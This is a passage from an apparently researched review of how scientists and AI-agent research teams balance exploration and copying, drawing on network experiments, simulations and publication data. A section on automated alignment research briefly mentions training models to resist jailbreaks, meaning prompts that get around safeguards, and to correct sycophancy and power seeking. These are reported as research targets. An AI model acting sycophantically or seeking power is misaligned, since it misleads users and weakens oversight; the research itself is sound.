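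To reduce waste without a lottery, Gross and Bergstrom suggest rewarding completed research or letting program officers scout for promising people. Both would keep human judgment and avoid long proposals, but they would also favor scientists who already have a record or the right contacts. This could make it harder for newcomers to get funding for unproven directions.

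## Experiments with groups of people

Simulations of rugged landscapes give conflicting results on whether limited communication helps a group search, partly because they assume different rules for how people copy one another. Experiments observe how people behave instead of assuming these rules. A researcher typically links volunteers by computer, gives them a problem with a hidden best answer, and varies who can see whose attempts.

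### Searching for a hidden peak

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), Mason, Jones and Goldstone had students guess numbers between 0 and 100. A hidden formula, plus some random noise, determined the score for each guess, and students saw their own and their neighbors' guesses and scores. Fully connected groups did best when the formula had a single peak, while groups with mostly local links did best when the problem required broader exploration, much as Lazer and Friedman's simulation had predicted.

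Mason and Watts got the opposite result on a larger search problem in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). They ran 256 online games in which 16 people searched a map with one high peak and several lower ones. In each of 15 rounds, a player chose a point and saw its value, along with the choices and values of three neighbors. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), which reruns the game with language models, reports that the original experiment used eight networks, in which the average distance between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 links. In Mason and Watts's experiment, groups with shorter average distances earned more, even on complex maps.

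Mason and Watts attributed this to how people decided when to explore and when to copy. Lazer and Friedman's simulated people copy a better approach exactly, so they all end up in the same place. According to He and colleagues' summary of the explanation, real players copied only partly and imprecisely. On a map, someone who lands near a neighbor's good point learns the value of a new point, so copying doesn't stop the search. A group on a low peak can also leave it in one move, because players can choose any point on the map at any time.

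Clustering may matter as much as distance. A network is clustered when a person's neighbors are also linked to each other. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, point out that less clustered groups explored more in both Lazer and Friedman's simulation and Mason and Watts's experiment. Someone who sees several neighbors at the same point has more reason to join them. Comparing the eight networks cannot separate the effects of clustering and distance, because the networks with longer distances also tended to be more clustered.

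The experiment also provides little evidence about complete sharing, because even in the most efficient network, each player saw the results of only 3 of the other 15.

### Combining separate discoveries

Some approaches become possible only after an earlier discovery. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, built this into a game in which players mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virus. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient and began a separate line of discoveries, A or B. A player could follow either line for three steps, but going further required the third discovery from both.

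According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, the players were 144 students in groups of six, and each had 72 trials. In fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies. The other groups were split into three pairs, and from the 36th trial on, players occasionally visited another pair. The percentages Derex and Boyd report correspond to 12 groups of each kind.

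| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Third step of line A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Third step of line B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

If the connections made no difference, a gap as wide as seven to none would occur in about one experiment in 200. All seven groups that made both discoveries then combined them.

Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. Once a fully connected group had advanced along one line, the early steps of the other line were worth less than what the group already had, so its members had no immediate reason to try them. These groups reached their best remedy after 35 trials on average and did not improve on it in the rest of the game. Members of the separate pairs copied success just as readily but had fewer successes to copy.

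Separation did not guarantee that the pairs would divide the work. In three of the partly connected groups, all three pairs followed the same line, so they had nothing to combine. This is the number expected if each pair picks a line at random, since all three would then agree a quarter of the time. In two other groups, the pairs started on different lines, but a visit led them to converge before they had finished both. Assigning one pair to each line and delaying the visits might have helped some of these groups, which is an argument for coordination as well as limited contact.

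Derex and Boyd designed the game to reward combining the lines, so it is not evidence of how often research has this structure. They argue that technology often does, and give the example of the bench vise, which combines a screw with a lever.

### Sharing facts and sharing theories

Scientists have to gather facts as well as interpret them. Shore and colleagues studied both in a detective game played by groups of 16. Players had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. Once a minute, a player could search a database for a clue. Players could also pass clues to their neighbors and look at their neighbors' current answers. Players earned money for every minute they had a correct answer entered, but did not learn during the game whether it was correct.

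The researchers analyzed 51 games played by 352 people on four networks. One network had four tightly linked groups of four people, called cliques, with a few links between them. Another arranged such cliques in a hierarchy. A third replaced some links within cliques with shortcuts across the network, and the last was a ring. The table gives the estimates for inexperienced players on one of the three problems. Clustering is the share of possible links among a person's neighbors that exist, averaged over everyone in the network.

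| Network | Clustering | Times each fact was found | Different theories | Group's pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliques | 0.67 | 4.0 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Hierarchy | 0.73 | 4.1 | 36 | $3.66 |
| Shortcuts | 0.30 | 4.2 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Ring | 0 | 4.8 | 41 | $3.26 |

Clustering helped players avoid looking for clues that others had already found, but it also led them to copy one another's theories. Among players who copied a theory, those in more clustered positions were more likely to copy a wrong one. Players in clustered networks still tended to earn more, probably because this problem depended heavily on collecting enough clues. Paying by the minute also rewarded groups that reached the answer early.

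The evidence that clustering raises pay is weaker than the evidence that it changes how people search. People on the ring had only two neighbors, compared with an average of about three and a half in the other networks, and having fewer neighbors could also explain why they did badly. Comparing the cliques with the network with shortcuts is fairer, but the difference in pay was only just statistically significant. People in the network with shortcuts earned less, even though they were fewer links apart on average.

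Shore and colleagues suggest that people should share raw information widely but keep their working theories to themselves. A field could come close to this by publishing data before interpretations. The separation would be imperfect because, as they acknowledge, people's theories determine which facts they look for.

### Taking breaks from one another

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018), Bernstein, Shore and Lazer asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Members saw each other's routes in every round in some groups, only in certain rounds in others, and never in the rest.

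Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but made groups less likely to find the best one. Groups with intermittent contact had a high average, like those in constant contact, but also found the best route often, as groups whose members worked alone did. The largest improvements came when people saw each other's work after a period apart. These results are stronger evidence that temporary separation helps than those from Derex and Boyd's remedy game, because the groups with constant and intermittent contact differed only in when they saw each other's work. In the remedy game, players in the partly connected groups also saw fewer people at a time.

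### Teams of data scientists

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) used a problem closer to research. They asked 180 people with training in statistics to choose which variables to include in a predictive model. One problem had 14 variables to choose from, which gave 16,384 possible models. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem for 15 rounds. One group was fully connected, and the other was arranged in a lattice where each person had four neighbors. Each group had 10 people in seven of the trials and 20 in the other.

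In each round, a player could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's model. If a change made the model worse, the program restored the previous one. The program showed members of fully connected groups only the four best models, so that everyone had the same amount to read.

After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the lattice groups. By the end, the lattice groups had the better average and the better top model in all eight trials. If the networks made no difference, the chance of the same one doing better in every trial would be 1 in 128. The lattice groups found the best possible model in four trials, while the fully connected groups never did.

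People explored equally often in the lattice and fully connected networks, but the lattice groups tried 36% more distinct models on average. In the fully connected groups, 64% immediately copied the best available model. In the problem with 14 variables, each model has 14 others that differ from it by a single change. Ten people working on the same model therefore have only 14 new models to try between them, compared with 140 if they are all working on very different models. Copying can therefore reduce the number of distinct models a group tries without reducing the number of attempts its members make.

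The program imposed much of the behavior that Lazer and Friedman had assumed, including making small changes, copying exactly and rejecting worse results. The experiment therefore shows that their result can hold for real people under those rules, but it doesn't show that people would follow the rules without being made to. Brackbill and Centola think the rules describe organizations under pressure to show continual improvement. A laboratory that needs steady results to renew its grant might be in this position.

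### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Feedback during the task | Possible next moves | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason, Jones and Goldstone | Noisy score | Any number | Depended on the problem |
| Mason and Watts | Exact score | Any point on the map | Shorter distances |
| Derex and Boyd | Exact score | Mixtures of unlocked ingredients | Pairs with occasional contact |
| Shore and colleagues | No score | Any answer | Clustered networks, by pay |
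| Bernstein, Shore and Lazer | Exact length | Any route | Intermittent contact |
| Brackbill and Centola | Exact score | One small change, or an exact copy | Four neighbors each |

Noise in the payoffs cannot explain the main conflict in the results, because players saw exact scores both in the experiments where efficient networks did better and in those where they did worse. The lack of noise in most of the experiments does limit what they can show about the Zollman effect, in which unlucky results make a community abandon a good option. Most of these groups instead risked settling on a mediocre solution whose value they knew exactly.

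In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026), participants repeatedly guessed an unknown fact from an uncertain private signal and their neighbors' earlier guesses. They reacted too little to new information and did not copy better-informed neighbors enough. In Zollman's model, such stubbornness can make full sharing safer. But these participants received their evidence instead of choosing what to test, so the experiment does not show whether a community would stop testing a good option too soon.

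The conflicting results depend more on when researchers measure success than on how long the task lasts. Mason and Watts used 15 rounds, as did Brackbill and Centola, but the two studies reached opposite conclusions, so the length of the task does not explain the conflict. Fully connected groups started well in both the remedy game and the data science competitions. If Derex and Boyd had stopped just before the pairs made contact, they would have concluded that full connection was better.

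The most likely explanation is a combination of how people copy and where they can go afterwards. Players on a map can copy loosely and leave a low peak at any time. In the data science task, copying was exact and players could change only one variable at a time, so the whole group could get stuck on an early leader's solution. In the remedy game, sharing could also stop the group from developing the other half of a valuable combination. Working together on a solution differs from copying one. In a simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025), sparse networks did better when people mostly copied, and dense networks did better when they mostly collaborated.

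Part of the disagreement may also come from calling networks "efficient" or "inefficient" without a common scale. The average distance between people in Brackbill and Centola's ten-person lattice was 1.67 links, less than the 2.20 in Mason and Watts's most efficient network. Both results could be right if the best level of contact is between that of a complete network and that of a very sparse one, as in Jonard and colleagues' simulations. This is only a possibility, since the groups also differed in size and task.

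Findings on centralized networks also conflict. Mason (2011) reported that decentralized networks helped groups most in a search task. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports an experiment with 1,620 people in which a central core could help by keeping people at the edges from influencing one another too much. The core helped only when influence ran both ways between it and the edges.

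### From games to research

In these games, a player who copied a good solution earned as much from it as the person who found it. Mason describes the resulting conflict, in which copying is better for the individual but exploring is better for the group. Scientists have less reason to copy a discovery, because the priority rule gives little or no credit for repeating one. But they also risk more by exploring, since a scientist whose project fails may lose her next job, while a player whose attempt fails loses only a few points or cents. The games leave out both pressures, so they cannot show how readily scientists would crowd onto a leading plan.

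The problems were also small and had answers that the researchers could check. A computer could quickly test all 16,384 models in the data science example, whereas nobody can list every approach to an open scientific problem. Most players saw the value of an attempt within seconds, but in fields where it may take years to discover that a promising result is false, people could copy mistakes for much longer.

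Separating people can have drawbacks that do not appear in a short game. Derex and Boyd note that their players learned new techniques with almost no effort, while small isolated groups in the real world can lose skills. Shore and colleagues warn that their players had no history of trust or shared experience and could pass on information easily. Real research groups may share less information than their formal links suggest, so cutting those links could leave them with too little contact.

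Most of these experiments also compare groups with other groups. *The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) describes the central puzzle as whether a group can outperform a capable individual working alone. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues) discusses a comparison in which individuals given repeated sessions, adding up to the same total time, did better than people in any other condition. For a short puzzle, one person's accumulated experience may help more than any arrangement of links between people. A research field cannot replace a hundred careers with one career a hundred times as long, so it has to divide the work even where a single learner would be more efficient.

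## Research communities made of language models

Researchers can have volunteers play a search game for fifteen rounds, but they cannot rerun ten years of a scientific career under different rules. Since 2025, several groups have tried to do something similar with agents, which are programs that repeatedly ask a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, what to do next and then do it.

In the older simulations, a formula determines where each scientist moves. Language-model agents read papers, write proposals and judge one another's work in words, so the designer does not have to supply a rule for choosing an approach. However, nobody knows exactly what rule the agents follow, and a small change in their instructions can alter it.

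Some of these communities still produce simulated results. In *Scientific Liquidity Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulate two communities, one of 10 researchers and one of 18. A language model chooses whether each researcher does research, publishes or collaborates, but the program decides by chance whether the research succeeds. The two communities registered 342 papers, and all six attempts to replicate a result failed. Wu and colleagues conclude that verification is the bottleneck, but a formula in their program sets how often replications succeed. In other communities, agents write code and run real experiments, so they can learn something about the world. Designers mostly offer the communities with simulated results as models of human science. Findings from communities that run real experiments concern AI research teams and apply to people only by analogy.

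### Ten simulated years of careers

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an academic world in which every researcher is a copy of one language model, Qwen3-32B. Each year, agents choose among 53 research directions, submit papers to conferences, review one another's submissions and apply for grants. An agent submits a real computer science paper from the matching year, between 2016 and 2025, as its own instead of writing one. Three other agents score it after reading the title and abstract, and conferences normally accept the top 30%.

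In the study of careers, each agent starts with 100 units of money. A project costs 10 a year, resubmitting a rejected paper costs 5, and a grant brings in 20. An agent that runs out of money leaves.

Each agent has one of three strategies. Explorers favor distant moves into new areas, exploiters prefer to continue their current work, and cautious explorers move often but stay near what they know. To check that the agents behaved this way, Jin and colleagues turned each paper's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between each agent's consecutive papers. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of runs.

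| Strategy | Average distance from previous paper | Papers accepted | Still active in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 0.82 | 29.8% | 41.1% |
| Cautious explorers | 0.67 | 37.2% | about 53% |
| Exploiters | 0.43 | 39.2% | about 53% |

Cautious explorers lost little compared with exploiters, and other agents cited the explorers' work more. Bolder moves were riskier but earned nearly as many citations per submission. Conferences accepted 48.0% of the papers closest to an agent's recent work and 21.8% of the most distant ones. Within three years, the accepted papers averaged 0.95 citations in the closest group and 1.98 in the most distant. Multiplying acceptance rate by average citations gives about 0.46 citations per submission for the closest papers and 0.43 for the most distant.

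The reason it failed is unclear. Reviewers did not know who had submitted a paper, so they cannot have penalized an agent for leaving its field. The agents also cannot have done worse work in unfamiliar fields, as people might, because human scientists had already written the papers. The difference must come from which papers the agents picked or where they sent them.

Failure then led agents to drop out. An agent that always has a project and never wins a grant spends its 100 units in ten years, so survival depends largely on grants, and the agents who award them look at publication records. Explorers were at first more likely than the others to stay active, but became less likely to as rejections accumulated.

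To study whole communities, Jin and colleagues ran ten sets of three worlds that differed only in their mix of strategies. They measured the variety of topics on a scale from 0, when every agent chooses the same direction, to 1, when agents spread evenly over all 53. Worlds with mostly cautious explorers had the most variety, scoring 0.11 higher than worlds with mostly exploiters and ending with 8.5 more active directions. Worlds with mostly explorers began with more variety and lost it as explorers ran out of money, but averaged over the decade, they trailed the cautious worlds by only about 0.017. This is stronger evidence against filling a field with exploiters than for preferring cautious explorers to bold ones.

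Jin and colleagues offer their results as guidance for academic institutions and suggest that policies to encourage exploration should also help explorers stay active. This advice is sensible for human scientists too, since those who lose their jobs stop exploring. But the size of the effect depends on invented costs and on one model's preferences among papers. The list of research directions was also fixed, so agents could not start new ones.

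### A search game for sixteen copies

Agents in Science Utopia start with different expertise, whereas He et al. studied agents that initially differ only in their place in a network. They had sixteen copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b play Mason and Watts's map game. They wanted to learn about AI teams and used the human data as a reference.

Network shape made no detectable difference at first. The agents chose the exact center of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 opening moves, so sixteen agents learned only what one would have.

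He and colleagues then added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first point at random. Shorter distances now helped, as they had with people. The gap between the most and least efficient networks was about 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, while the added sentence raised the average payoff by 9.4 points.

Even after a random start, the agents soon converged. By the last round they were 2 to 3 units apart on average, compared with 10 for people, and the network no longer affected their payoffs. Agents chose a point close to a neighbor's previous choice in 86% of moves, compared with 54% for people, and their copying was less closely related to their scores than people's was. The experiment shows that a sparse network cannot preserve diversity if the agents start with similar choices. However, He and colleagues tested only one language model with one basic set of instructions, and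 another model might not start at the center.

### Isolated agents with the same ideas

Contact between language-model agents can even increase the variety among them. Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, built ASCollab, in which 16 agents based on GPT-4o analyze real data on kidney cancer, pancreatic cancer and lymphoma without being given a question. Each agent has an assigned specialty and style of work, and writes a report in each of 40 rounds. Other agents review the reports, partly for originality, and the best half go into an archive that all the agents can search.

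For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran agents with the same settings but no archive and no way to find collaborators. These agents drifted toward a small set of genes, and almost half of their findings overlapped substantially. The 25 top-ranked findings from the connected agents included no duplicates, and an expert rated them higher for novelty and quality.

In Derex and Boyd's remedy game, by contrast, separating people helped them develop different lines of discovery. The results probably differ partly because copies of a model tend to have the same ideas when they work apart, and an archive shows them which ideas others have already used. The tasks also differed, since ASCollab rewarded many separate findings while the game rewarded one combination. Liu and colleagues removed the archive and the collaboration together, so their comparison cannot show which mattered more.

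Separate copies of a language model do not always converge on the same ideas. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight agents working independently on one research task settled into five groups of similar ideas and stayed in them even when given considerably more computing time. Chance had produced some variety, but some agents still pursued similar approaches.

### Dividing a budget among plans

A research system also has to choose which ideas to test. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, give their system a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The system keeps a tree of research plans. It picks among the branches it has already tested with probability proportional to Q^α, where Q is the average score of the attempts in a branch. The exponent α is 1 divided by the share of the budget that remains, capped at 10.

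If two branches have average scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the system picks the better one 55% of the time when the whole budget is left (α = 1), 59% when half is left (α = 2), and 86% when a tenth is left. This follows the logic of the bandit problem, in which exploring is worth more when more tries remain.

Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, which keeps revising its current best attempt. On twelve tasks that required rediscovering published findings about AI, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 and AutoResearch 0.702, with the same token budget and half as many attempts. Without the task most favorable to PrimeScientist, the averages were 0.753 and 0.727. Each system ran each task only once.

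Their evidence for the changing exponent itself is weaker. On eight tasks where only the selection rule varied, the adaptive rule averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always picking the best branch and 0.546 for picking at random. In a second test with a smaller model, the adaptive rule averaged 0.537, compared with 0.507 for a rule that strongly favored the best branch and 0.502 for random choice. A rule with a moderate, fixed exponent came last at 0.452. There is no obvious reason for a moderate rule to do worse than both extremes, so chance may explain differences of this size.

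Like a funding lottery, the rule can choose only among existing proposals, and here one model writes them all.

### Institutions for ten thousand agents

In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) hope that institutions can keep a large population varied. They cite a study in which only about 200 of 4,000 research ideas from language models (5%) were not duplicates.

Their society has about ten thousand agents, but a few hundred lead researchers make the proposals and direct the rest. Some leads are mavericks or followers, much as in the landscape models, and others are skeptics who try to replicate or refute the society's results. A human "mayor" announces calls for proposals, each with a budget, but assigns no tasks. Three AI judges score every proposal for method, value and boldness.

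In the first call, the mayor asked for better ways to train language models without naming a technique. The work converged on one idea, growing a large model from a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported that this reached the same quality with about 30% less computing, but the laboratories that tested the claim do not all agree. On a 100-point scale, scores for boldness were about twelve points lower than the other two scores, either because few proposals were bold or because the judge scoring boldness was harsh.

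The convergence may come from shared taste, but it may also come from the calls, which narrowed as the mayor wrote each later one in response to the laboratories' papers. An open call that named no direction drew unrelated topics. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with unorganized agents or with a central planner given the same computing resources. They also suggest using the society to find out which mix of mavericks and followers suits which problem, a question the landscape models did not settle. The answer would apply to these agents, and researchers would still have to check whether it holds for human scientists.

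### Automated alignment research

Two projects on AI alignment gave agents different starting points, but the agents' approaches stayed different in only one of them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They scored results on a scale where 0 means no improvement on the weak model and 1 means matching a strong model trained on correct answers.

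In one team, each agent received its own direction, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes as intentionally ambiguous. For example, one agent was told to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another to consider giving some training data more weight. The second team received no directions.

The team with directions kept working on varied methods, improved faster and finished with a higher score. The other team soon concentrated on a few methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The best score from agents with directions was 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in a week of tuning existing methods. When Wen and colleagues instead had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, those ideas also clustered around self-training, and the results were much worse. However, their main comparison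 has only one team on each side, and one of the top methods gave no clear improvement when they tried it on a production model.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found less benefit from variety. Teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behavior. For each kind, they mostly converged on one method. For sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% were to train the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

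Chen and colleagues also started some teams with five different ideas from human experts. The task was to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. These teams showed more variety than the others only early on, and they finished no better. This comparison is more reliable than the one between two teams of nine because it had seven runs for each type of team, but it covers only one problem.

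Variety may have mattered less here because the method favored by the literature already worked fairly well. *AIM* (2026) includes a theoretical analysis in which covering many directions becomes more valuable when few of the many plausible ones are good. The agents also followed evidence to some extent, changing their main training method on two of the ten problems once another performed better.

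Having the right approach available still made a large difference. In a test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted one team to plain imitation of example answers, though the team could construct any examples it liked. This team proposed more methods than any other in the test, yet it closed at most 4.5% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. A team free to use any method closed 26.4%. Each condition was run only once, but the results suggest that more attempts at one approach cannot replace a better approach.

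Requiring novelty is another way to make agents try different approaches. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as new enough, the agents scored at least as well as before. In separate behavioral audits, the resulting method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

Both projects used problems that can be scored automatically, so agents could notice when an unfamiliar method worked better. Much alignment research has no such score, so a team whose agents all favor the same method would have less reason to abandon it.

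### How many approaches a large population holds

The formula for parallel research illustrates how much shared taste could reduce the benefit of trying many paths. If every pair of research paths has a correlation of 0.75, the best of 1,000 paths exceeds the average by about 1.62 standard deviations, which is about as good as the best of twelve independent paths. The 0.75 is only illustrative because none of these studies measured the correlation, and different starting points or a shared archive might lower it. But the number of agents clearly overstates how many independent approaches a population is trying.

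Using several language models may reduce the similarity among agents less than expected. Asaria and colleagues cite evidence that agents resemble one another even when their models come from different families.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared ideas from agents with those in human papers and found that the agents matched the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than their approaches and research plans. Combining agents with people may therefore add methods that people in a field would not have tried. This finding does not show whether those methods are any good or how much the agents differ from one another.

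## Records of how scientists choose problems

Publication and grant records show what scientists chose when their careers depended on the choice, whereas volunteers in search games and agents built from language models work under rules that a researcher set. The records can test some of the formal models' assumptions, such as how readily scientists leave familiar topics and how little reward a runner-up receives. But they rarely include projects that failed before publication, and they cannot include approaches that nobody tried.

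### Familiar and new combinations of chemicals

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied 6.46 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles. They counted a link between two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article. They called a link a repeat if the two chemicals had appeared together in an article from an earlier year, new if scientists had studied both chemicals but never together, and a jump if it involved a chemical that had not appeared before.

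Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. These shares barely changed, although the number of chemicals in the database grew about tenfold over roughly the same period.

Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists increasingly favor established knowledge. In 1983 there were 22 untested pairs of chemicals for every known pair, and by 2008 there were 188. Repeats of known pairs outnumbered links between untested pairs by about 6.9 to 1, so scientists were about 150 times as likely to choose a given known pair as a given untested one in 1983 (6.9 × 22), and about 1,300 times as likely in 2008. But ten times as many chemicals make about a hundred times as many possible pairs, and most of these may not be worth testing. Foster and colleagues reply that scientists are missing opportunities even if they can rule out most pairs in advance. They may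 be right, but the data do not show how many good pairs remain.

Counting links also exaggerates how much research repeats earlier work. An article on ten chemicals contributes 45 links, and one new link among 44 repeats may be the whole point of the article. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes scientists as six times more likely to do repeat studies than studies that create new links, but the ratio compares links, not studies. Ball, in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, points out that a chemist can discover how a known drug works without adding a link.

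Publication records also understate exploration because they leave out unpublished failures. Suppose 90% of repeat projects are published but only 30% of riskier ones are. If riskier projects make up 14% of the literature, they made up about a third of attempted projects.

Riskier projects receive more citations when they are published. Foster and colleagues calculated how often such projects would have to succeed to receive as many citations per attempt as repeat projects.

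| Type of article | Mean citations | Success rate needed, relative to repeat projects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat links only | 8.38 | – |
| At least one new link, no new chemical | 11.00 | 76% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

If 90% of repeat projects succeed, projects with a new chemical are the better bet only if more than 58% of them succeed. Foster and colleagues think this unlikely, so they conclude that a scientist who wants only citations should stick to repeats. This is plausible, but it depends on a guess about failures they could not observe.

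"Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies" suggests that scientists take risks anyway because they hope for extraordinary recognition, much as Kitcher's model builders hope for the prize. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry used the riskier strategies more often than typical scientists. This does not prove that taking risks won them the prizes, because scientists with secure jobs and large laboratories can also tolerate more failures.

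### The speed of the search

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), asked whether biomedical scientists could have found the same links with fewer experiments. Ball explains that they built a network from papers published between 1976 and 2010 and described research strategies with five parameters, including the preference for central molecules (those with many links). They judged a strategy by how many experiments it needed to find a given share of the network.

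A study that tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer concluded that scientists' actual choices slow discovery, especially in mature fields. As a field aged, scientists concentrated more on central molecules, whereas the efficient strategies became riskier and sought more distant connections. In the bandit problem, exploring is worth most at the start, but that problem involves slot machines that can keep paying, whereas a link between molecules is a discovery only once. Pöyhönen's model, in which scientists gradually use up a topic, is a closer match.

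Rzhetsky and colleagues also found that publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery, because other scientists would not repeat them.

They measure efficiency against the network that scientists had found by the end of the period, so the simulation shows only how quickly another strategy would rediscover known links. It does not show whether a bolder community would have found links that are still unknown or wasted years on pairs with nothing to find.

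The preference for familiar subjects extends beyond chemicals. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) found it in three decades of discoveries about how genes and proteins interact in baker's yeast. The paper also found that, despite this preference, the most studied subjects changed much more often than chance would predict.

In *A crowded frontier*, Evans attributes the narrowness to the rapid circulation of results, which crowds scientists onto the same frontier. This is the mechanism in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. But scientists might also stay close to their current work because changing direction is difficult. According to the American Economic Association's summary of a 2020 study by Kyle Myers, scientists responded much more readily to calls for proposals on new topics at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when the topic was close to their existing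 work, and the cost of inducing them to change direction was high. Most of the simulated scientists in the models can change approach without difficulty. If real ones cannot, slowing the circulation of results would do little to spread them out.

### Laboratories that explore

Between 2000 and 2015, the NIH spent $1.3 billion on laboratories that determined the three-dimensional structures of proteins, in a program that recorded failures as well as successes. Zhuo (2025), in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, analyzed the program's records of 961,260 experimental trials on 335,553 proteins. About 98% of the trials failed. Each protein is like a slot machine, except that only the first success has much value, because a second structure of the same protein adds little.

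Zhuo fitted several decision rules to the daily choices of the four largest laboratories from 2005 onward. The best fit was a version of a rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average result. In the standard version, an option's score is

average result + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of trials on all options and n the number on this one. Suppose there have been 1,000 trials altogether. An option with 100 successes in 200 trials scores 0.50 + 0.26 = 0.76, while one with 15 successes in 50 scores 0.30 + 0.53 = 0.83. The rule picks the second, despite its lower success rate. In the version that fitted best, the bonus also favored more recent projects.

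Unlike the scientists in Zollman's model, these laboratories therefore did not always choose the option that looked best. Zhuo's simulations suggest that they were right not to, since purely exploitative rules did worse in every laboratory. One laboratory could have increased its total reward by up to 28% if it had tried its options first and then committed to the best one.

The program was unusual, however, because the NIH set annual targets and approved the list of proteins, and the laboratories shared their results in a database that helped them predict which trials would succeed. In the first phase, before these arrangements existed, staff often recorded their reasons for choosing a project as "ad hoc". Zhuo's results are better evidence that laboratories can explore sensibly with good records than that scientists usually do so. Zhuo also took the list of proteins as given, so the study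 does not cover the choice of which proteins to put on it.

### How much the runner-up loses

Most structural biologists outside such programs compete to publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much they lose when a rival publishes first. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams uploaded the same structure before any of them could see a rival's. These races involved about 5% of all projects.

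The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, or about 44% of the two papers' combined total. Under the priority rule as Strevens describes it, the loser would get nothing. Losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, and most of their loss in citations came from publishing in less prestigious journals.

Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work. The drop was 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received 46%, less than the laboratory it beat. This supports Rubin and Schneider's objection that a discoverer's social position affects who gets the credit.

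Scientists overestimate both their chance of being scooped and the citations they would lose. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, compared with about 3% in the data. The biologists also expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations, compared with the actual 21%. Since people choose projects according to what they expect, the models should perhaps use 59% instead of 21%.

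The difference affects the decision in the earlier example, where a scientist can publish a result worth 60 units today or wait a year to make it worth 100, with a 20% risk that each rival publishes first. If the runner-up keeps 79% of the credit, she should wait however many rivals she has, because she would get 79 units even if a rival beat her. If she expects to keep only 41%, she should publish now if she has at least six rivals, compared with at least three under winner-take-all.

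The 21% penalty applies only to teams that had finished their work. Teams scooped earlier can change their projects, and they took 1.4 years longer to finish, often adding structures or more analysis of what the protein does. Top journals rarely, if ever, accept a paper whose authors were scooped before submitting it. Both teams in these races found the same structure, whereas rival teams in some other fields reach different answers. The data therefore show how structural biology rewards duplication, but not how it rewards someone who tries a different approach.

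### What racing does to quality

Losing a race may harm scientists less than they fear, but they still rush. To test the model of haste in *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting, from what scientists knew beforehand, how many citations its structure would earn. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, and teams finished their structures more than two months sooner. Those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse on technical measures of quality, such as the finest detail the experiment could resolve.

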